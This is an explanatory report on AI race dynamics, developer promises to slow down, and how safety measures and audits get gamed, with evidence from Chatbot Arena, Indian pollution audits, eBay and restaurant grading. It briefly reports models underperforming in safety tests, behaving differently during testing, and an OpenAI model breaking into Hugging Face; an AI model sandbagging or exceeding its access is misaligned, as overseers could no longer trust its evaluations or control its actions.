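In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* to introduce a model of two companies that keep improving their technology until each decides to stop for good.

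A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Progress also risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits, but this risk disappears once both stop advancing. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs its own gain from moving further ahead. Neither fears stopping there, because its rival will see that it has stopped and do the same.

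That point may still be far too dangerous for everyone else. Suppose progress raises a company's profits at a rate of 50% a year, while the risk of disaster starts at a rate of 10% a year and grows by about half each year. In one version of the model, both companies stop after about four years, when the risk also reaches a rate of 50% a year. By then, there is a 63% chance that a disaster has happened. A monopolist would stop at the same point, because it too counts only its own lost profits.

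Delays make the race harder to stop. When news of a rival's decision arrives late, a company that stops first may see the other race on for years. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. A company may also suspect that its rival will never stop. In the paper's main example, disaster comes after one year on average if the race continues. With an average delay of two years, a company will stop first only if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival is willing to stop too. A company that thinks the danger is smaller needs more trust in its rival before it will stop. At a risk of 0.6 a year, the minimum chance rises to 38%.

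Faster news that a rival has stopped can make companies less likely to stop. Suppose each of two companies sees about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive, both may stop at an agreed moment, because waiting for confirmation would be too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting becomes attractive, so each waits for the other and both race until disaster. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a willing rival would soon follow.

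In *Import AI 468*, Clark summarizes the paper's lesson as "trust, but verify" and compares it to nuclear arms control. The example suggests a stricter lesson for auditors, because a modest improvement in verification could destroy an agreement that a large improvement would have saved.

*Racing to Ruin* disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about information mainly because the two models give competitors different kinds of it. Teams in the older model learn each other's ability, then choose once and can't respond to what a rival does, so a narrow lead only tempts the leader to cut corners. Companies in *Racing to Ruin* learn whether a rival has stopped and can stop in reply. They also keep earning money after they stop, whereas at full enmity a team in the older model has nothing to lose if it doesn't win. Askell and colleagues are closer to *Racing to Ruin*, since they focus on what a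 rival does and expect companies to deal with each other again.

It also matters whether stopping would end the risk. Fudenberg and Koh find that if existing technology would still pose a risk after both companies stop, the companies are restrained by how fast the risk is growing. A severe but steady risk wouldn't stop the race, because companies that may soon lose everything have little left to protect.

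### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can try to make cooperation easier by promising to be careful if its rivals are. OpenAI made a related promise in 2018, saying that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. An auditor would struggle to enforce this promise, because people could argue about whether a rival was safety-conscious or close to success.

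A promise to match a rival's pace would be easier to check. In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to slow down enough for safety research to catch up, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down in this way without government intervention. The companies can pause and restart development, unlike those in their earlier paper. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, and each company can develop its technology at a speed of up to 1. Disaster becomes possible when the leading company gets ahead of safety research.

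Each company promises to keep pace with safety research as long as the other does, and to race for ever if the other breaks ranks. The promise is credible only if racing is risky enough. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk of running ahead is constant, the results depend on two cut-offs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a slower pace.
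- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria, so expectations decide which one happens.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α at 0.4 a year, β at 0.2 and safety research moving at half speed, the cut-off risks are 10% and 20% a year. If safety research moved at 90% of full speed, they would fall to 2% and 4%. Faster safety research makes a slower pace easier to sustain because companies lose less by waiting for it.

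Secret models weaken the promise. A company that speeds up internally can build a lead before its rival notices and keep it after the rival responds. With the same numbers (half-speed safety research and a 25% discount rate), a 12% annual risk would hold the companies to the slower pace only if each could see the other's hidden progress within about 17 months. At 11%, the limit is about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in companies could shorten the delay. Audits of unreleased models would then be useful to competitors as well as customers.

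The model has only two companies and assumes a perfectly clear measure of progress. A real agreement would need every serious competitor to join, including foreign ones, and antitrust authorities might treat a promise among rivals to slow down as collusion. Critics have also warned that government help with such a slowdown could mainly protect the profits of today's leading companies.

Another approach is to reduce the reward for being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two reasons why developers race: the prize for speed, and each developer's tendency to count only its own share of the danger they all face. Without the prize, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 12%. If the prize remains but each developer takes the full shared danger into account, it is 33%. The model assumes the race's intensity, so the figures are a better guide to the relative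 strength of the two reasons than to the real danger.

A proposal published in 2026 aims to reduce the reward for getting ahead by requiring developers to give researchers at rival companies access to any model they use internally. A company with an outstanding coding model can now use it to build better models in every other field. If competitors could use it too, most of that advantage would disappear, and each company would have less reason to rush to automate AI research. Outside safety teams might also notice dangers that the owner had missed, as with the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face.

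The plan would need a law, and officials would have to stop companies from offering rivals a weakened version or charging absurd prices. Companies would still earn a lot of money from ordinary customers who use their coding models. According to the proposal itself, helping weaker developers catch up would probably speed up AI progress at first, which is a serious drawback if Armstrong and colleagues are right that narrow leads are dangerous. An embedded evaluator could warn competitors that a company was racing ahead without giving them the model they would need to catch up.

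## How measures of safety are gamed

Customers, insurers and rivals can respond only to what someone has measured. If a grade or an audit score brings a developer business, the developer has a reason to raise it as cheaply as possible, which may not mean making its models safer.

The problem is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 paper on monetary policy for the Reserve Bank of Australia. He observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says the American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably had the idea first. Campbell, writing about social programmes, described contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' test results and taught the pupils the answers. He also warned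 that a measure could damage the activity it was supposed to monitor. Where officials judged the police by the share of crimes they solved, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to extra burglaries, perhaps including some he hadn't committed.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

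A safety measure can mislead even when no developer cheats, an effect called regressional Goodhart. Every score contains some error, so picking the highest scorer partly selects for luck. Suppose developers' true safety and the errors in an auditor's scores both follow bell curves with the same spread. A developer that scores 20 points above the mean is then expected to be only 10 points safer than the mean, so an insurer that gives it a discount for all 20 points is partly rewarding luck. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the damage depends on how the errors are distributed. The measure remains useful if they follow a bell curve, but if huge errors are common enough, higher scores among the top scorers tend to mean worse results.

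An extremal failure happens when a measure works over its ordinary range but stops working beyond it. Models that refuse more requests about poisons may generally be safer. But if a developer pushed the refusal rate to 100%, its model wouldn't tell a doctor how to treat a poisoned child.

The causal kind occurs when a developer acts on the measure instead of on what produced it. For example, Larkfield might notice that its teams with the longest safety reports have the fewest incidents, and order every team to write long reports. But the original reports were long because careful teams had more tests to describe, so the order would lengthen reports without improving safety.

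In the adversarial kind, someone with different goals exploits the measure. In the standard example, which may be untrue, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. If Larkfield paid its engineers for every security flaw they found, some might leave flaws in their code to find later.

The first three failures can occur even when a developer means well, and an auditor can reduce them with better statistics or a better understanding of how safety work produces results. Adversarial gaming is harder to deal with because the developer can adapt to each correction.

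### Rewarding half of the job

Holmstrom's repairman decided only how hard to work, so he could not neglect one duty for another. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers with several duties, some of which are hard to measure. One example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover.

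Suppose Larkfield has 10 units of effort for safety. It puts a units into things an auditor can score, such as blocking known methods of attack, and b units into things the auditor can't score, such as looking for dangers that nobody has thought of. True safety is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either kind helps less than the one before. The score is only √a. Larkfield splits its effort evenly if it cares about both kinds of safety equally, but shifts effort towards a if the market rewards the score.

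| Effort (a, b) | Score | True safety | Total effort needed, at this split, to match the true safety of the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 8, 2 | 2.83 (up 26%) | 4.24 (down 5%) | 11.1 |
| 10, 0 | 3.16 (up 41%) | 3.16 (down 29%) | 20 |

The middle row shows the effect of a moderate reward, which makes Larkfield value scored safety twice as much as unscored safety. The last row shows the effect of an overwhelming reward. Customers see a 41% improvement, although Larkfield has become 29% less safe.

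Rewards can also make a company work harder, and the last column shows how much harder Larkfield would have to work to make up for the distortion. To be as safe as before, it would need 11% more effort under the moderate reward and twice the effort under the overwhelming one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best reward for the measured task can be zero. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder and can tell whether he finishes on time, but can't measure his attention to detail. Careless work is worthless to her, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of careful work for a flat fee. If he can shift effort freely between the two tasks, any bonus for punctuality makes him put all his effort into finishing on time, so she does best to pay only the flat fee. Commercial construction contracts often include bonuses or penalties for timing, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute to commercial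 buyers being better able to check quality.

Weak rewards therefore work better than strong ones when the unmeasured work is important, competes with the measured work for the same staff and computers, and would partly get done without a reward. If one of these conditions fails, a stronger reward may be better. For example, a developer that would otherwise do no safety work at all goes from a true safety of 0 to 3.16 under the overwhelming reward. And if good records make strange behaviour easier to investigate, a reward for keeping records will also encourage investigation. Public ratings give careful and careless developers the same reward, so a reward strong enough to improve the careless ones could make the careful ones neglect whatever the rating leaves out.

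Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Larkfield could pay bonuses to engineers who fix known security holes and fixed salaries to researchers who look for new dangers. That would protect the researchers' time but not their budget, since managers who wanted a better grade could still move money from the researchers to the engineers.

### How developers raise their scores

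Some of the best evidence of gaming in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of models. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score, and a 100-point lead over another model means winning about 64% of votes against it if there are no ties. The ranking measures popularity, but developers would have similar reasons to game a safety ranking that affected their sales.

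*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the ranking. The study found that some companies had tested many unnamed versions of a model in private and published the score of only one. In samples of contests from January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google.

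Testing many versions of a model can raise a developer's score through luck alone. To demonstrate this, researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between their scores is noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the better of two results benefits from the noise. If each score has a margin of error of 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 21 points too high on average.

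LMArena's better answer is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the advantage from luck shrinks. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it then falls towards zero. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest a much larger gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. Luck therefore probably gives little lasting benefit, although a launch may get most of its publicity before the advantage shrinks.

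Developers can also learn what the voters like. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with the same amount of training but different shares of Chatbot Arena data. They tested the copies on 500 questions from the ranking's users and had another AI model judge the answers. The copy with no Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the copy with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. The improvement did not carry over to a separate exam of general knowledge, where the copy with no Arena data scored 66.5% and the copy with 70% scored 65.9%. LMArena points out that a fixed set of questions with an AI judge is not the live ranking, though Singh and colleagues say that the two produce very similar rankings.

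The operators also argue that private testing is a good way for companies to find the version people like best. That is reasonable if people can use that version. Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, rose to second place, but the ranked version was "optimized for conversationality" and seems to have differed from the one offered to users, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

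In May 2025 LMArena changed its policy to mark a released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in, if more than ten versions had been in private testing at once. It also promised a public list of retired models. But it still gave private test results only to the developer, whereas Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every result and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

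A developer can also get credit for safety without doing any safety work, if the safety test mostly measures ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how common this was. They combined the results of 12 ability tests into a single ability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings. Many of the safety tests correlated highly with ability. For MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 79%, higher than the average correlation between two ability tests (67.5%). MT-Bench scores also rose with the amount of computation used in training, so a company could improve its "alignment" score by building a bigger model.

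A high correlation with capability means that a safety test can't distinguish a careful developer from a rich one, though it doesn't prove that the test is worthless, since a more capable model may well make fewer dangerous mistakes. The models in the study are from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole calculation with current ones. Ren and colleagues found that scores on one of the tests, Chatbot Arena, tracked general ability, and a later training experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that a developer can also raise those scores without improving general ability. Ren and colleagues recommend that the makers of each new safety test report its correlation with capability, which would take little effort and would help a ratings firm choose its tests.

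Even when no one is cheating, test scores can mislead readers who compare them if the test conditions change. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (2026) traces how companies ran SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. The essay's author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the test. Anthropic used 489 of the tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave the model a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's extended reasoning. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 attempts, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five attempts at maximum effort. OpenAI used 477 tasks. If a model solved 350 tasks, its score would be 70% on the full set, but could be as high as 73.4% on a set that left out 23 of its failures. The essay attributes some of these changes to the rush before a launch, not to cheating.

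OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in early 2026 after finding that leading models could recite parts of the test from memory, according to *Evaluating AI Capabilities*. Models may also behave differently during testing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that some underperform in safety tests, according to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

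### Defences and what they cost

An auditor who arrives without warning sees how a company works on an ordinary day. Suppose Larkfield requires two people to approve any copying of a model, and an auditor visits on 12 random working days out of 250. If Larkfield breaks the rule on a tenth of days, the auditor has about a 72% chance of catching it. If it breaks the rule on only one day, the chance is about 5%. Surprise visits are therefore much better at exposing bad habits than a single reckless decision. They also disrupt work, require auditors to have permanent access to the premises, and can't replace tests before a release, since the company decides when to release. Regulators can also re-check auditors' work at random, as a trial in India did with pollution auditors.

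Test questions are hard to keep secret because they have to be given to the model. Singh and colleagues point out that a company that runs its own model for the ranking can collect every question the model receives. A test may therefore stay secret only until its first use, unless the auditor runs the model on computers the developer can't monitor. The developer would then have to trust the auditor with its most valuable property. Outsiders also can't check whether hidden questions are fair or even sensible. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private organisations that hide some or all of their testing methods.

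Rotating the measures can restore the balance between tasks. Suppose an auditor could score either a or b, and chose between them by tossing a coin after Larkfield had done the work. Larkfield's average score would be half of √a + √b, which is half its true safety, so its best plan would be the even split. This works only if Larkfield can't predict the choice and the auditor can measure b, so rotation won't make a company look for dangers that nobody can score. The auditor must also develop twice as many tests, and investors can't tell whether a change in the score comes from a change in the company's work or from the coin toss.

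Using two measures together can also expose fraud, because falsifying both consistently is harder than falsifying one. That is another advantage of the separate thresholds for money and compute that Casper and colleagues recommend.

Another option is to let the auditor choose what to examine after seeing the company's records. Scale AI, which sells evaluations and so has an interest in the matter, complains that model developers now control what gets tested, how, and what the public learns. An auditor with this freedom could follow up an odd entry in Larkfield's log that no checklist would have covered. But two auditors might then reach different verdicts on the same company. Larkfield could reasonably object that it didn't know the rules, and investors would find it harder to compare its grade with a rival's. Discretion also makes it riskier to let the company choose its auditor.

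An auditor who measures outcomes doesn't have to guess which precautions work. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues for continuing to evaluate AI systems while they are in use, because fixed tests and short trials reveal little about their real effects. An auditor could, for instance, count customers' losses from fraud or leaked data. But companies can improve their outcomes by avoiding difficult cases, as some surgeons did by turning away very sick patients. Larkfield could refuse to serve hospitals and power stations, which might then buy from a less careful developer. It could also hide incidents. Outcome measures are also too late for catastrophes, since they record harm only after it has happened.

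*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that developers give an outside organisation access to a nearly final version of a model at least a week before its release. The organisation would test the model under standard conditions and publish the results on launch day. If the developer thought the model needed special tools to perform well, the organisation could test it with and without them and report both scores. Ideally, the testers would be nonprofits funded by companies, governments and donors, with no dominant funder and no company representatives on their boards. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on common methods and publish a joint report.

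This would largely solve the problem of changing test conditions, and government institutes have started working on the methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) advises outside evaluators on how to run existing automated tests. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the network's shared practice covers the settings used when a model answers and the rules for scoring its answers.

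Under the plan, the developer would choose which tests to request, so it could leave out those it expected to fail. It could also submit several versions and release the best, unless the testers published every result. The essay acknowledges that it is hard to verify that the tested model is the one sold. A week is also short for anything beyond automated tests, and a longer wait would cost the developer sales.

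It is also unclear why developers would join. The essay suggests that once one company submits to independent tests, its rivals' refusal will look suspicious. This is the unravelling argument again, and it depends on customers noticing which companies refuse. The essay's stronger suggestion is that governments and large companies should refuse to sign big contracts for models that no outsider has tested.

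Standard tests also give every developer the same target, so making scores easier to compare can make them easier to game. An auditor could reduce this problem by running a public test alongside a hidden one of equal difficulty. If Larkfield scores 90 on the public test and 70 on the hidden one, while its rivals score about 75 on both, it has probably trained for the public test. But two tests cost more than one, and an auditor that relies on Larkfield's fees might prefer not to publish the hidden test's score.

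## Experiments on paid auditors and seller reputation

Economists have tested whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they inspect no longer choose or pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court order had required heavily polluting plants there to be audited every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator.

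Plants paid about $480 per audit on average, although proper measurements at a typical textile mill cost about $800. Many auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up the numbers, even though the regulator could withdraw a firm's certification for false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Brundage and colleagues would give an overseer of AI auditors a similar power to withdraw certification, but Gujarat's experience suggests that this threat achieves little unless somebody checks the auditors' work.

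### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. At 233 of them, the researchers changed the rules in four ways. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat $900 from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700. The other 240 plants kept the old system.

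Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups, which directly tested the auditors' honesty.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particles: auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: colleges' readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

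Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the particle limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

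Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the average effect, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. They tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant, against costs of $1,300.

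The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so an honest report put mainly the worst polluters at risk. The state required the audits, yet roughly 30% of plants filed no report in a given year. The trial shows that honest audits can make an existing legal threat more effective, but it can't show whether a market would have punished polluters, because the reports did not go to customers.

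The trial also cannot show which of the four changes produced its results, because the plants got all four together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, and auditors who weren't randomly assigned could still win clients by being known as lenient. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus, because the pollution that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. But the bonus began for everyone under the new system at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise. The trial is therefore weak evidence for paying AI auditors from a pool without also re-checking their work.

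### What a good name is worth on eBay

Buyers on the auction site eBay rate sellers, and everyone can see the scores, so sellers have reputations to protect. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) measured what a good score was worth. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new account. He gave every buyer the same service.

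Buyers were willing to pay the established account about 8% more than the new ones, or roughly $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The established account also sold 63% of its lots, against 56% for the new accounts. The premium is uncertain, with a margin of error from about 1% less to 19% more. Some of it may also have come from Swanson's previous customers, who were more common among the established account's bidders.

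The researchers then bought postcards from three of the new accounts and left complaints that the goods were not as described. In 35 more pairs, the accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never clicked through to the complaints. Customers who saw only an overall grade for an AI developer might miss one serious failing.

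The experiment measured the reward for a good reputation, but it couldn't show whether that reward keeps sellers honest, because the same dealer ran every account. As a rough estimate from the earlier formula, if Larkfield earns an 8% premium, values next year's dollar at 80 cents and has a 50% chance of getting caught skimping, it will stay honest as long as skimping saves less than 16% of a year's sales. That is a substantial incentive, but eBay buyers pay the premium to protect themselves rather than to protect strangers.

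### Ratings and the fear of revenge

Reputation also depends on honest ratings. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) found that eBay users often gave the same kind of rating they had received, which distorted the information that buyers relied on. Until 2007, buyers and sellers rated each other in public, and either could wait to see the other's rating first. When both left a poor rating, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions, but earlier research cited by Resnick and colleagues found that sellers received negative ratings only about 1% of the time.

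Bolton and colleagues tested two remedies on 192 students in a laboratory market. In each round, three buyers bid for an item, and the seller chose its quality after the auction had set the price. Some groups used eBay's old rating system. In others, neither side saw the other's rating until both had finished rating. A third set of groups kept the old system but let buyers add a detailed rating that the seller could not see or answer.

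Under the old system, traders achieved 47% of the possible gains from trade. The detailed ratings raised those gains by 27%, because sellers delivered better quality and buyers bid more. Hiding both ratings raised them by 16%, though that increase could have been due to chance. It also reduced the share of buyers who left ratings from about 80% to 68%.

eBay, which the researchers were advising, introduced detailed ratings in 2007. It showed sellers only their averages, and only after at least ten ratings. Some buyers used the new ratings to hide their criticism. Among those who gave the lowest detailed marks, about 15% still left a positive public rating. Sellers almost never retaliated against them, but gave a negative rating to 47% of those who had criticised them openly. Sellers with good detailed ratings also became more likely to sell their goods, and those with poor ones less likely,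 though eBay did not allow the researchers to publish the figures.

Small changes to the rules can also make ratings less reliable. eBay once let traders withdraw negative ratings by mutual agreement, to encourage sellers to fix problems. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) later found in laboratory markets that this option led traders to rate each other strategically and reduced trust.

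Outside testers of AI models may also soften their criticism if a developer can refuse them access next time. eBay's solution would be hard to copy because it relies on hiding each critic among many others. A developer with three outside testers could probably guess which one had complained. Testers would be safer if the developer could not decide who tested its next model.

### Labels on AI products

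No randomised trial of AI audits appears to exist, but several experiments have tested how individual users respond to labels and certificates. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Their adviser was either a human or an AI, and the AI came with a certificate from a reliable agency, a mathematical proof that it followed their preferences, or neither. The certificate and the proof had almost no effect on trust, which depended much more on whether people were told the investment had succeeded or failed.

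People value a label more when it clearly protects their own money. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people a personalised AI shopping assistant that would earn them more but might leak their data to a seller's pricing algorithm. When people knew the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant, the same share as when the risk was an equally costly random surcharge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak deterred more of them. Participants could then bid some of their earnings for a label that would reveal whether a new assistant was safe, and on average they bid more than it was worth to them. But the label was perfectly accurate, which no AI audit can be, and the potential loss was the buyer's own.

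Warnings have had smaller effects. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered their trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again by less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced them.

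Users could easily switch if a label did persuade them. In a survey for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 86% of respondents had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both. Respondents also chose between imaginary AI plans that differed in price, use of their data and sponsored answers. Like the other experiments, the survey did not measure what people would pay to protect someone else. The studies also don't show how a bank or hospital would respond to an audit report, since businesses may have specialists to read it and more to lose.

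### Applying the results to a handful of developers

Auditors who depend on the AI developers they audit face the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors did, so changing who picks, pays and checks them would probably help. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI developers. They also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, though American experience suggests that concern for reputation isn't enough without oversight.

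A similar trial on AI developers would reveal little because there are so few of them. If researchers randomly gave three of six developers independent auditors, those three would all turn out safer than the other three one time in 20 by luck, even if the auditors had no effect. Randomising within companies, as Swanson did with his postcards, would work better. Researchers could pick half of a developer's safety claims at random, tell the auditor that a second team might re-check those, then secretly re-check some from both halves. That would show whether the prospect of re-checks made the auditor more honest, but not whether honest audits made the developer safer. The state may also find it harder to punish one of six leading AI developers than one of several hundred textile mills.

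Another difficulty is that the risk of rare harms is hard to measure. Auditors can measure a factory's pollution on any working day, and an eBay buyer soon sees whether the postcards match their description, but nobody can routinely measure the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. AI auditors must therefore mostly check precautions, and they could report on them with perfect accuracy without knowing whether the precautions were enough.

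Gujarat's accuracy bonus depended on an agreed measure. The auditors and the colleges tested for the same pollutants in the same places with the same methods, so a large gap between their results probably meant that the auditor had been careless or dishonest. Two honest AI auditors, however, might disagree about whether a model was dangerous. If their pay depended on agreeing, each would have a reason to give the conventional answer and keep quiet about an unusual worry.

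A re-check in Gujarat took a short visit and some laboratory tests. Repeating a moderately thorough AI audit would be expensive and occupy scarce specialists for months, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. A second team could more easily repeat a sample of narrow checks, such as whether two people approved each copy of a model or whether the model still blocked a known attack. Re-checking as Gujarat did suits such checks much better than a judgment that a model is safe to release.

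## Public grades and disclosure in other industries

Gujarat's audit reports went to a regulator, so customers and investors could not react to them. Elsewhere, governments and ratings firms have published information about restaurants, surgeons, factories and companies, and researchers have measured what happened next. None of these cases was a randomised trial, so each study's conclusions depend on how well it estimates what would have happened without publication.

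### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later Los Angeles County began giving each restaurant a card after its inspection, with an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s and the numerical score for anything lower. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but restaurants had not displayed the results in their windows. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, while others let owners choose.

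Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Where restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards, the cards raised hygiene scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. For a restaurant with average sales of $260,000 a year, an A was worth about $13,000 more in annual revenue than a B.

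Once the cards appeared, suspiciously many restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation to spare a restaurant a B. Since better scores did not prove that kitchens were cleaner, they turned to hospital records. In 1998, admissions for illnesses that usually come from food fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Their full statistical model estimated that compulsory cards cut these admissions by 20%.

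Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the finding was published. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the debates the paper identified, but that the evidence does not support it.

Salmonella caused 61% of the hospital admissions in the original data. Southern California had just suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. The outbreak peaked around 1994, and Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. They were therefore comparing a county that was recovering from an outbreak with a state that had largely escaped it. Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants:

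| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

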